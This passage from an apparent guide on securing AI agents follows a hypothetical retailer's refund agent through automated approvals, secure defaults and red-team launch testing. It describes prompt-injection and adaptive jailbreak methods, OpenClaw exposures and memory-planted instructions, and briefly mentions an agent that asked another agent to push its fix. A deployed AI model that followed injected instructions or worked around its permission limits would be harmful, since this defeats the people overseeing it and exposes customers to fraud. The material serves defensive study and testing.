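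When a sampled approval turns out to be wrong, engineers should look for other systems that were wrongly approved for the same reason. If a fixed rule made the approval, they can list every system that passed on the same answers. If a model made it, there may be no exact set of matching cases, so they have to search for similar systems and review those again. Anthropic makes such a search possible by recording the signals and reasoning behind every automated approval, although a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its decision.

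### Who answers for an automated approval

A company is responsible to outsiders for what its AI does, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. A retailer could hardly expect to escape responsibility for a faulty agent because software had approved it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji similarly argue that Meta's leaders remain accountable for the company's policies whatever an AI risk assessment concludes. Protti doesn't dispute this, and writes that people make the rules for how Meta uses and oversees AI.

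It is harder to assign responsibility inside the company. When a person approves a system, there is a name on the form. An automated approval involves a team that described the system, someone who wrote the rule or chose the model, and a manager who decided which systems could skip human review. Each of them can plausibly blame the others. The retailer can prevent this by agreeing in advance who answers for which failure:

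| What went wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The team declared that the agent couldn't change customer records, but it could | The product team |
| A rule approved an agent that could split refunds | The security engineer named as the rule's owner |
| The AI reviewer overlooked the account takeover | The CISO, who allowed it to approve agents in that risk tier |
| Customers exploited a weakness that everyone knew about | The head of customer service, who signed the risk acceptance |

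The last row matters because people can easily mistake an automated approval for a risk acceptance, as they did with FedRAMP authorisations. The approval means only that the software found no reason to stop the launch or call in a person. The head of customer service still has to accept whatever risk remains, because a model has no budget or customers to lose. That person could accept the risk for a whole class of low-risk systems once a year instead of signing for each one.

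Companies must also decide which automated decisions a person must confirm. Schmidt wanted a skilled person to confirm any action that blocks something, because a model's answers can vary. That makes sense when a mistaken block could cut off a customer. In a launch review, though, mistaken approvals are harder to notice than mistaken refusals, because they can stay hidden for months, whereas a team that is refused will soon complain. The retailer might therefore let software refuse any agent but approve only those in the lower tiers, and let teams appeal refusals to a reviewer.

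Amazon has advertised for engineers to build a platform that would clear "the vast majority" of code changes without human review and send the rest to security engineers. It promises reviews in "zero minutes instead of two weeks". At that speed, a faulty rule could approve hundreds of changes before anyone checked a sample. The rule's owner needs to be able to suspend it the same day and send its cases back to human reviewers, which works only if the company still employs enough of them.

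## Secure default configurations

Besides using people, rules and models to review what a team has built, a company can change what the team starts with. The reviewer of the refund agent objected that its look-up tool returned the whole customer record. If the retailer's shared platform had supplied a tool that returned only the order's date, price and refunds so far, the team would probably have used it and avoided the problem before review.

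### Standards, defaults and enforced settings

A secure default protects a system until someone deliberately turns it off. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) compares software with cars. Traction control is like a default, because a driver can switch it off but it comes back on when the car restarts. Crumple zones are like an enforced setting, since they are part of the car's structure and nobody can switch them off.

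A central standard doesn't change any system by itself. Suppose the retailer wants to restrict the network addresses that its agents can contact. It could do so in three ways:

- It writes a standard that an agent may contact only the services it needs. Each team works out what those are and configures its own agent.
- It sets a default, so that a new agent can reach only the order database, the payment service and the mail server. A team that wants anything else adds it to the list.
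- It enforces a setting, so that the company's network refuses connections to outside addresses whatever the team puts on its list.

A secure default protects a busy team's agent even if the team ignores it, which a written standard can't do. Enforcing the default also stops a team that wants to do something unsafe, but somebody then has to handle the legitimate exceptions. The retailer still needs the standard so that the platform's builders know which settings to choose and an auditor has something to check.

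### How AWS put safe settings into a framework

Schaal reports that most of the problems AWS's reviewers found came from developers who made reasonable decisions on top of unsafe defaults. He also reports that developers built 93% of new applications at AWS with the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a framework for defining storage, servers and other cloud resources in code. The security team could therefore reach nearly every new application by changing one tool.

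The team added a mechanism called property injection. When a developer's code requests a storage bucket, the framework combines the developer's settings with the security team's and then creates the bucket. The developer doesn't write extra code or open a ticket, and no reviewer has to look at those settings.

The framework combines the security team's settings with the developer's, and the order determines whether the security team's settings are defaults or enforced. In the public version that AWS documents, later values override earlier ones, so a developer can override the security team's settings only if those settings come first. AWS warns that the feature isn't meant for enforcing compliance and points companies that need enforcement to other tools.

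Developers who built on the framework from Schaal's team got the secure settings automatically, while those who built elsewhere joined the review queue. Schaal writes that developers chose the framework because it was faster and that the queue shrank without any new reviewers, but he doesn't say by how much. The 30% reduction in review time that he reports came from the decision trees that AWS added afterwards.

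Google's *Secure by Design* describes a similar exchange, in which products built on the company's secure web frameworks can go through an automated launch review. Clinton reports that when non-technical employees at Anthropic submit code, automatic prompts steer them towards hosting their apps on an internal platform, where the security team can see the apps.

Invented figures can illustrate how a paved road could help the retailer's four reviewers. Suppose 60% of requests come from agents on the shared platform, and these take half a day to review because the platform has already settled the network, logging and payment settings. The others still take two days. The average falls to 1.1 days, so the team can finish about 18 reviews a week instead of ten. It could then keep up with the 12 requests a week that were more than it could handle before.

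AWS had an advantage because its developers already shared a framework. If the retailer's teams build agents with six different tools, the retailer has to persuade most teams to switch to the same tool before that tool's defaults will have much effect.

### Evidence from Google and Microsoft

The best figures on secure defaults come from ordinary software. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser with that user's access to the site. For example, an attacker might put a script in the title of a photo album, and a vulnerable website would run it for everyone who opened the album. A large application can have hundreds of places where one mistake creates this flaw, and Kern argues that training developers and reviewing their code can't prevent every mistake.

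Wang, Bangert and Kern describe in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* how Google changed its programming tools so that the compiler rejects code that sends ordinary text to a risky browser function. Developers must use replacements that accept only "safe" types, which can be created only with tools that check or clean the text. A developer who forgets the rule gets an error message almost at once. A team that needs a forbidden function can ask security experts for an exemption.

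In one heavily developed product, outsiders reported ten flaws of this kind in the year before adoption, two in the year of adoption and one in the year after. These numbers are small, and the team was among the first to follow the rules strictly, so the company-wide change is stronger evidence. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) reports that a decade earlier, Google typically found tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024, the count was in the low single digits across all applications built on the new frameworks. Google later put it at less than one report a year, averaged over three years and hundreds of applications.

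Google had no control group, and it introduced other protections over the same period. But Wang and colleagues found that a growing share of the remaining flaws came from old code that didn't use the safe tools. If outside researchers had lost interest in XSS, reports about old and new code should have fallen together.

The rules caused little friction. In the first months of large-scale adoption, the security team received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average, while developers made roughly 10,000 weekly submissions involving JavaScript. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of Google's JavaScript files had an exemption.

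However, a compiler that refuses to build unsafe code is an enforced setting with exemptions. Better evidence about defaults that customers can turn off comes from Microsoft's experience with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The table uses figures Microsoft published in 2023.

| What Microsoft did for business customers | Share of users with multi-factor authentication |
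|---|---|
| Promoted it as an option, up to 2017 | 0.7% |
| Made it free for everyone in 2018 | 1.8% about a year later |
| Turned it on by default for new organisations from 2019 | Over 25% |
| Extended the default to existing organisations from 2022 | Just over 37% in 2023 |

Microsoft attributes part of the increase to 25% to changes in working life during the pandemic. Even so, more than 80% of new organisations left the default on, as did more than 94% of existing organisations that received it. Removing the charge had added only about one percentage point.

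The number of break-ins the default prevented is less certain. Organisations with it had 80% fewer compromises than those without, but this compares two groups of customers, not the same customers before and after. Weinert (2022) wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that Microsoft would start with customers who didn't use its more advanced access controls. These were often small organisations, which may attract different attacks and have fewer accounts to compromise.

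Account hacking fell by more than 80% after Microsoft began in 2013 to require a second factor on every consumer account and to block sign-ins after 60 days if the user hadn't added one. This was again a requirement rather than a default. In October 2024, Microsoft began to move its business customers in the same direction by making multi-factor authentication mandatory for signing in to Azure, its cloud service. The earlier default had already led most organisations to accept the protection, so the new rule mainly affected those that hadn't.

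### Settings for the refund agent

Google and Microsoft were dealing with well-understood weaknesses that had known remedies. Prompt injection has no complete remedy, so an agent's defaults have to limit what happens after an attack succeeds. The retailer's platform might give every new customer-service agent these settings:

| Protection | Setting if the team does nothing | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
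| Least privilege | The agent sees only the date, price and refunds so far for the order in question | A security reviewer |
| Isolated execution | Each email gets a temporary machine with no stored passwords and no memory of earlier emails | The platform team |
| Network allowlist | The agent can reach the order database, the payment service and the mail server | The product team for internal services, a reviewer for outside addresses |
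| Spending limit | £0, so the agent can only draft refunds | The head of customer service, up to £500 a day |
| Approval for irreversible actions | An employee confirms every refund and account change | The head of customer service, for refunds up to £100 |

If an agent's spending limit starts at zero, the agent can't pay anyone until somebody decides that it should. If the limit is later set at £500 a day, fraud is still possible, but a fraud that begins on Friday night can't cost £20,000 by Monday.

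The temporary machine protects against instructions that an attacker plants for later. The open-source AI assistant OpenClaw stored text from web pages in its memory the same way it stored its user's commands, according to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Deleting the refund agent's machine after each email also deletes any planted instruction, unless the agent has already written it into a customer's record.

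Anthropic uses similar limits for its own coding agents, which run on remote machines with a network allowlist. Clinton explains that an injected instruction can't make an agent send data to an arbitrary address, only to a small set of services that the company monitors. An allowlist can't stop the refund agent from leaking data by email, though, because its job is to reply to strangers. The retailer can make the platform send replies only to the customer's confirmed address, and the narrow look-up tool limits the data an attacker could steal.

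Permissions can also be temporary. The Frontier Model Forum describes a possible approach that gives an agent a permission for one task and removes it immediately afterwards. The Forum warns that this is awkward for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. The approach suits refunds well because each email is a separate job. The payment service could accept a request only while that customer's email is open, and only for the order the email concerns.

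### Why limits belong on access

A payment service can refuse an unauthorised transaction whatever the model does. The retailer could write all these rules into the model's instructions in five minutes, without engineers, and a written policy greatly reduced an older model's unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's workplace tests. But the attacker's email also reaches the model as text, and the model might follow it.

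The Forum makes the same argument about damage. The same attack email, sent to the same model, could achieve little if the agent runs in a tight sandbox with few tools, but expose private data if the agent has stored passwords and broad access to files.

Instructions also depend on assumptions about what a model will try. After Anthropic's fault-finding agent asked another agent to push its fix, Clinton decided to limit what an agent can reach and do, because neither its instructions nor people's beliefs about its abilities reliably restrain it. The fault-finding agent can write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. An engineer can check those three permissions after every upgrade, but nobody can list everything a new model might do with a paragraph of instructions.

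A limit works only if the agent can't change it. OpenClaw lets a model edit some of its own configuration, and its developers kept a list of settings the model must not change. The list became incomplete as new features added settings. According to an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, a compromised model could change settings that affected command execution and credential forwarding, and the changes could survive a restart. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a list of permitted ones, so the model can't change a setting that the developers forget to list.

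Access limits are cruder than instructions. The payment service can check that £35 is going to the right card, but not whether the kettle was broken. The Forum describes a more precise technique called CaMeL, which turns a trusted command into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from while the program runs. For the refund agent, the trusted command could be the retailer's fixed procedure. Text from an email could supply the reason for a refund but couldn't determine the recipient. Instructions remain useful for everything that software can't check, such as how to apologise or when to suspect a false claim.

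### AI products with weak defaults

OpenClaw, which became popular in the last week of January 2026, runs on a user's own machine and can act through email, calendars and other services. Its owner controls it through a web page, so anyone else who reaches that page and gets past the login may control it too. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 of these control pages on the public internet on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier, though most still required an access token.

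Other counts were higher. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026) reported more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The search methods differed, so the rise partly reflects better searching. One address can also have several instances.

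According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard maintained that OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default, including the public internet. Censys reported that the default was to listen only to the user's own computer. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a community check of the code, found that the default depended on how people installed the program. An ordinary installation was local only. The supplied configuration for Docker, which runs software in a sealed container, opened it to the network because a program in a container can't otherwise receive outside connections. Many of the exposed owners may therefore have accepted an open default, while others had changed a local-only default to reach their assistant from elsewhere. The project recommended a more secure method of remote access, but it took more work.

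MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January, read the passwords and keys for connected applications, and got full control of the container by chatting to the agent. MITRE also lists deleting files and sending data to outsiders among the actions that needed no approval. The community analysis disputes this and finds that the current code asks for confirmation by default. Even if it does, MITRE documents another attack in which an intruder could turn the confirmation off.

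OpenClaw's developers tightened the login check on 26 January. According to the project's current documentation, *Network exposure*, the program will not start with an exposed connection unless the owner has set up a login. It also rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords in its own instructions. Containers still open to the network by default for convenience, but the developers made the login mandatory.

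Microsoft corrected a weak default before most customers could receive it. In May 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft planned to turn Recall on during the set-up of new Copilot+ PCs. Researchers who tried an early version found that other software on the machine could read the text Recall had collected. On 7 June, before those PCs went on sale, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that opening it would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check. It then postponed the feature until a general release in April 2025, so the original default affected only people who tested early versions.

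From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) will require products with digital elements to reach the market with a secure default configuration and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must also be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. The Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

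The Act covers products that companies supply to others. It would apply to a firm that sells refund-agent software in the EU, but not to an agent the retailer builds for its own use. Open-source software not supplied commercially is largely exempt. The Act leaves much to the manufacturer's risk assessment and doesn't list the settings an AI agent needs, so a supplier could comply and still choose a spending limit that is too high for this retailer.

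### Where defaults stop helping

Few people change a default, but those who do may be the ones who most need its protection. For example, a team that connects its agent to a dozen outside suppliers has much more reason to change the network allowlist than a team that builds an ordinary agent. If 5% of the retailer's agents opt out but make half of all payments, reporting 95% coverage is misleading. The retailer should also count the money and customer records that the opted-out agents can access.

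Software can let people opt out of a safe default while discouraging them from doing so casually. Chrome hides the option to ignore a warning about a website's security certificate in an obscure part of the screen, so that engineers can find it but an attacker can't easily talk an ordinary user through it. OpenClaw starts the names of many risky settings with "dangerously", and its audit command lists the ones that are turned on. The retailer could borrow the idea of traction control and restore the safe setting whenever a team releases a new version, unless the team has a current waiver.

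A new default also leaves existing systems unchanged. Microsoft turned on multi-factor authentication for new business customers in 2019 but didn't start doing so for older ones until 2022. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78% of the exposed OpenClaw control pages still had a name the project had dropped in late January, so they were probably missing that month's security fixes too. Settings also drift as people make temporary changes and forget to undo them. OpenClaw's *Security* recommends a command that shows whether an installation has moved away from the defaults. On a shared platform, the retailer could run such a check on every agent each night.

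Some settings are secure because they stop the system from doing its job. If the refund agent can reach only three services, it can't check with the courier whether a parcel arrived, so an employee has to do it. If the daily limit is £500, the agent may stop paying honest customers by noon on the first working day after Christmas. Teams will turn off a default that keeps interfering with their work, or build their systems somewhere else.

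Microsoft tests new settings to find such problems early. When it introduced new access policies in 2023, the system spent 90 days recording what each policy would have blocked for customers, without blocking anything. For a more recent set of defaults, Microsoft chose settings that would have prevented problems in its past incidents and tried them in its own organisation first. The retailer could similarly apply a proposed limit to last December's refunds and count the honest customers who would have had to wait.

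A shared setting also exposes every system that uses it to the same flaw. Suppose that 30 teams each write a refund limit for their own agent, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. On average, 1.5 agents will have a faulty limit, and it is very unlikely that all 30 will. If all 30 agents instead use one limit in the payment service, and careful checking by specialists brings its chance of being wrong down to 1%, the expected number of faulty agents falls to 0.3. But if that limit is wrong, all 30 agents are exposed at once, and an attacker who discovers the flaw in one can use it on the others.

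The OpenClaw installations may be an example. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they were concentrated at large hosting companies, which suggested that people were reusing the same insecure set-up. Shared defaults are usually still worthwhile, because a single correction can also repair every system that uses them. Kern argues that experts can examine a few stable components far more thoroughly than they could every application. The retailer's platform therefore deserves its most careful review, even though it never answers a customer itself.

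Some attacks work even when every setting is correct. Schaal found that the injected settings dealt only with configuration, and that reviewers still had to judge application logic, logins, data handling and custom connections to other systems. MITRE describes an attack that OpenClaw's local-only default didn't prevent. The victim clicked a link, and a malicious web page used the victim's own browser to reach the assistant. The browser was on the same computer, so the connection was local. The refund agent's account takeover also worked with correct settings, because it combined two permissions that the agent was supposed to have.

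## Red-team tests as a condition of launch

A reviewer can spot a dangerous pair of permissions on paper, but some flaws appear only when somebody attacks the running system. Suppose two emails about the same £35 kettle reach the refund agent in the same second. The payment service checks both requests for an earlier refund before it records either new refund, so it pays £70. The retailer's written rule is correct, and the service passes the retailer's test program because the program sends one request at a time.

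Red-team tests can find failures like this. If the retailer requires an agent to pass a red-team test before launch, it also has to decide what counts as a pass. This is difficult because almost any agent fails if people attack it for long enough.

### From scope to retest

Microsoft set up an AI Red Team in 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, divide an attack into the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. The impact comes last in an attack but first in the planning, because testers who start from a possible harm are more likely to find something that matters. A test of the refund agent might go as follows:

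1. **Scope.** The testers get a copy of the complete agent, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. The retailer records the model version, the tools and the time available.
2. **Threat model.** The testers list the worst outcomes, such as paying twice for one order, and work back to who could cause them. The actor needn't be a criminal. An honest customer who clicks "send" twice could trigger the double refund.
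3. **Attacks.** The testers try each route and log every attempt, including the failures, since they can't calculate a success rate without them.
4. **Findings.** For each flaw, they write down the steps that reproduce it, how often those steps worked, and how much damage they did.
5. **Fix and retest.** The product team makes the payment service lock an order while it pays a refund. The testers repeat the attack with variations, then check that ordinary refunds still go through.

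The testers need the complete agent because the weakness may lie outside the model. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne, quoted in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), compares the model to an engine and advises companies to "red team the entire car". In one Microsoft operation, testers examined an AI application that processed videos and found an outdated video component through which a malicious file could reach internal systems. The application's team updated the component and cut off its network access.

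One round of red-team testing is seldom enough. Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without safety filters, then with them, and added more detectors after reviewing what still got through. In a final round on child safety, it made the filters stricter and accepted that they would also block some harmless images.

A test just before launch is also a bad time to learn that the agent should never have had one of its tools. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), the most expensive safety failures nearly always come from design mistakes that nobody questioned early on. By the time a red team finds them, engineers have built most of the system. The retailer could ask its testers to spend an afternoon helping with the threat model months before the full test.

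### Red-team tests and benchmarks

A benchmark runs the same cases against every system and scores them the same way, so people can compare the results. The attack set in the retailer's standard is a small benchmark. A red-team test takes much more work, and its results are harder to compare because two teams will try different things. But it can find failures that no benchmark covers yet, or that depend on how a particular company uses the model.

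Red-team findings often become benchmark cases. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, selected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition to test later models. Such a set becomes less useful over time, as developers train new models to resist the old attacks and attackers invent others.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

From 2021 to October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them. Testers should begin with what a system can do and where people will use it. Simple, handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. Red teaming is different from benchmarking. Automation lets a team cover more ground, but human judgement remains crucial. Harms such as bias are widespread and hard to measure. Language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, and the work of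 securing AI systems is never complete.

The team has grown since then. In 2025 it carried out more than 100 operations and did 1.5 times as much testing as the year before. But expert testing at Microsoft is still much more selective than review, with about four operations for every 100 of the nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews the company completed in the year to June 2026. That ratio isn't the share of products tested, because the two periods overlap by only six months and one operation may cover several products. If each operation still covered about 1.25 products, as the older totals suggest, the team would have tested roughly 125 products in 2025.

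Microsoft reserves central testing for high-impact technologies and uses. The founder of its red team wrote in SC Media that the team had tested every flagship Copilot, and that if an executive had talked about a Copilot on stage, the team had probably tested it before customers got it. A product's prominence is a fair guide to how many people a failure would affect, but not to the damage an obscure internal agent could do if it can pay suppliers. The retailer should therefore choose which agents to test centrally based on the losses each could cause.

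### What automated tools do

By 2024 the AI Red Team had too many products to test by hand. It built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes its six components. One connects to the system under test, another stores prompts, and a third rewrites prompts, for instance by translating them. A scorer evaluates the replies, a memory stores every exchange, and an "orchestrator" combines the other parts into an attack. The orchestrator can have one model write a prompt, read the target's reply and try again. Microsoft (2025) later built PyRIT into an automated testing agent on Foundry, its platform for AI developers.

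PyRIT helps security specialists search for unknown flaws in a finished system. RAMPART, which Microsoft built on top of it, lets a product's engineers write tests while they build the product. An engineer describes a scenario, such as an email with planted instructions, and the actions the agent must not take. RAMPART runs the scenario and checks which tools the agent called. The engineer can set the test to run after every code change and block any change that fails.

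Because a model may behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs". Microsoft gives the 80% only as an example, and it would be far too low for payments. The number of runs also matters. An agent that misbehaves 30% of the time would pass an 80% rule in about 38% of tests with ten runs, but in about 2% of tests with 100 runs.

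ASSERT starts from a written policy. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* mentions a support agent that should pay small refunds, pass likely fraud to a person and decline requests outside the policy. ASSERT drafts a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which experts can correct. It then generates test conversations from the list, runs the agent on them and records its tool calls. A language model judges each record and cites the part of the policy that supports its verdict.

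Those judgements agreed with human ones 80 to 90% of the time in Microsoft's checks, while people agreed with each other about 90% of the time. That is impressive, but not accurate enough to measure rare failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a real failure, and the judge misjudges 10% of the failures and 10% of the good conversations. It catches nine failures and wrongly flags 99 good conversations, so a true failure rate of 1% looks like almost 11%. Microsoft researchers have found that common red-team metrics and AI judges can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. For the refund agent, it is better to check the payment service's records wherever possible and have people read the conversations that the judge flags.

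People also have to decide which harms to test for and to combine weaknesses in different parts of a system into one attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine and cyber security, and relied on specialists for content that neither they nor a model could assess. ASSERT has a similar limit at the start of the process, because its tests will be vague if the policy behind them is.

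### Systems that had passed fixed tests

A real attacker can read a system's reply, work out what the defence missed and adjust the next attempt, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. A system can therefore score perfectly on a test that uses fixed attacks, which don't change in response to its replies, and still fail against a person who has a few hours to adapt.

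Researchers have repeatedly beaten defences with adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study in which such attacks beat 12 defences and another in which they beat all eight defences tested. Dziemian and colleagues note that some of the defences beaten this way had a reported attack success rate of 0%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that nobody should regard a defence as robust if its developers have tested it only against fixed attacks.

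The largest of the 2025 studies, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports on a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time in each of the 44 scenarios. When the organisers ran some of the best attacks against 19 models, most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

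Those models are now old, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra are much harder to fool. But the objection to fixed tests still applies, because a developer can train a new model on the published attacks. Passing the retailer's attack set is a reason to move on to live testers, who can change their approach when an attack fails.

### What can "fail" mean?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and Sinha warn that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A risk owner learns very little from hearing that an agent has passed red teaming without also knowing what the tests covered, how much effort went into them and what counted as a pass.

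If each malicious email has a 1% chance of fooling the refund agent and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
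|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a retailer makes its agent ten times harder to fool, an attacker has to send about ten times as many emails, which costs almost nothing.

Luck affects the test too. If the rule is that none of 100 attacks may succeed, an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 37% of the time. If the team can take the test up to three times and stop when it passes, the same agent gets through about 75% of the time. The retailer should therefore count every run on a given version of the agent.

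Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported that single attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in 95% of cases by the 15th try, but the actual figure was 78.6% by the 200th. Presumably some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. A real attacker would give up on the hard ones and concentrate on the easy ones.

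The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study could try an attack, see the response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3% of all attempts but 13% of submissions.

There are at least three ways to define a pass:

| Rule | The refund agent passes if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed | The result depends on which attacks the testers choose |
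| A limit on the damage | Testers who control the model still can't take more than £500 a day or see another customer's data | Software can't limit every kind of harm |
| No unfixed severe finding | Every severe flaw has a fix that survived a retest | Poor testers find nothing, so the agent passes |

**Threshold rate.** The retailer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below 1 in 1,000, and that result would cover only attacks like those tested. As in the retailer's standard, a threshold suits harms that software can't prevent, such as false promises. It is more useful if the retailer also limits the number of attempts. If the agent passes an order to an employee after three suspicious requests, an attack with a 1% success rate has about a 3% chance of succeeding per order, and the fraudster has to buy another kettle to continue.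 Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the general aim as making an attack cost more than it gains.

**Limit on the damage.** Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted text could produce any output. The testers can therefore take the model's place and send whatever requests they like to the payment service. This takes much less time than testing with thousands of malicious emails, and it covers tricks that nobody has invented yet. But a fraudster who stays just under £500 a day could take about £180,000 in a year, so the retailer also needs a monthly limit.

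A retailer could refuse to launch while any severe finding remains open, using a scale similar to Microsoft's published "Bug Bar", which sorts AI vulnerabilities by type and severity. The double refund would count as severe, and locking the order fixes it. Prompt injection is harder to fit into this rule because nobody can fix it completely. The retailer could close such a finding once the testers confirm that the worst result stays within the damage limit. Someone outside the product team should assign the severity, since a team with a launch date has an obvious reason to rate findings too low.

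For an agent that pays out money, the damage limit should be the main condition, because it depends least on the testers' ingenuity. The rule on severe findings adds protection against flaws in the payment service itself. A threshold rate is more useful as a warning that a new version has become easier to fool.

Whichever rule the retailer chooses, its tests must also include honest requests, as its standard does. In Microsoft's example of an ASSERT test, a travel-planning agent broke its policy in 60% of the scenarios and refused acceptable requests in 40%. A combined score might not have shown that the agent was both too lax and too strict.

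### Who should do the testing

The product team knows the agent best and can test it every day. Microsoft wants engineers to write and run RAMPART tests themselves and treat a failure like any other bug. But a team that assumed refund requests arrive one at a time is unlikely to test two at once, and a failure would delay its own launch.

A central team brings a fresh view and experience from other products. Microsoft's AI Red Team identifies risks but leaves the fixes to product teams, so its testers don't create work for themselves by reporting a flaw. Its members include a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, and it works closely with a separate team that attacks conventional software. The retailer needs a narrower range of skills, but it still needs people who can attack models and people who can attack conventional software, since someone good at fooling models may never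 think of the double refund.

A central team still works for the company and can't know everything. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft used ten outside firms for general AI testing and eight firms and government institutes for subjects such as biological and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) explains that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only governments have. Outsiders also find flaws without being asked to look. Some discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

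In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced gifts to 18 university laboratories and introduced a network of specialists who can join its tests. The gifts place no conditions on the research. The gift to NYU's Alignment Research Group was $25,000 (NYU, 2026). An unconditional gift leaves researchers freer than a testing contract does, but Microsoft still chooses who receives one.

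Even an outside firm adds little independence if the product team picks it, sets a narrow scope and edits the report. The CISO could instead choose the testers and agree the scope with them, and the risk owner could receive the full report at the same time as the product team. The retailer could reserve outside tests for the payment service and the shared platform, where one flaw would affect every agent.

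### Testing again when the model changes

The retailer's supplier will replace the model sooner or later, and a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. The 2025 competition found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Developers have since improved resistance a great deal, but an upgrade still may not suit this agent. Technology leaders' advice for 2027 also included retesting when models change, according to a November article, *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026).

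It makes sense for the retailer to retest old findings first, because the competition also showed that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. If the retailer has saved each finding as a RAMPART test, it can run all the tests against the new model overnight. It also needs people to try new attacks, at least on its riskiest agents, since the supplier may have trained the new model to resist the old ones. The tests that bypass the model don't need repeating unless the tools, permissions or limits have changed as well.

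Small differences between versions may be due to chance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeeded against the old model and 20 of 1,000 against the new one. Two equally secure models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 5,000 attacks on each model, 50 successes against the old one and 100 against the new one would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

A supplier can also change a model without announcing it, so the retailer could run the automated tests every week as well as after each announced upgrade, and call in the testers if the success rate jumps.

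## Central, federated and embedded security teams

So far, the retailer's four reviewers have all worked for the CISO. They could instead work for the divisions whose systems they review, or sit in the product teams that build those systems. Either move would change who pays and promotes them, which can affect what they are willing to report.

| | Central | Federated | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
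| Who writes the rules | The CISO's staff | The CISO's staff, though divisions may add stricter ones | The CISO's staff |
| Who applies them | One team of reviewers for the whole company | Each division's own security staff | A security engineer or trained developer inside the product team |
| Who pays the reviewers | The CISO | The division | The CISO or the product team |
| To whom they report | The CISO | The head of the division, often with a second line to the CISO | The CISO or the product manager |
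| Typical failure | Delay | Inconsistency | Capture by the team |

TechTarget treats embedding as part of the federated model because federated companies usually place security staff in their business units. The table lists the two separately because a division's reviewer examines systems that other people built, while an embedded engineer helps build the system. Many companies mix these arrangements. In TechTarget's hybrid model, a central team runs policy, architecture and shared platforms, and business units keep their own staff for work such as application security.

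### The refund agent in each arrangement

In the central arrangement, the refund agent goes into a queue and the next free reviewer takes it. That reviewer has seen agents from across the company, so after finding a flaw such as the split refund, they can quickly find other agents that share it. But the reviewer first has to learn how customer service verifies a customer's identity, and the product team has to wait.

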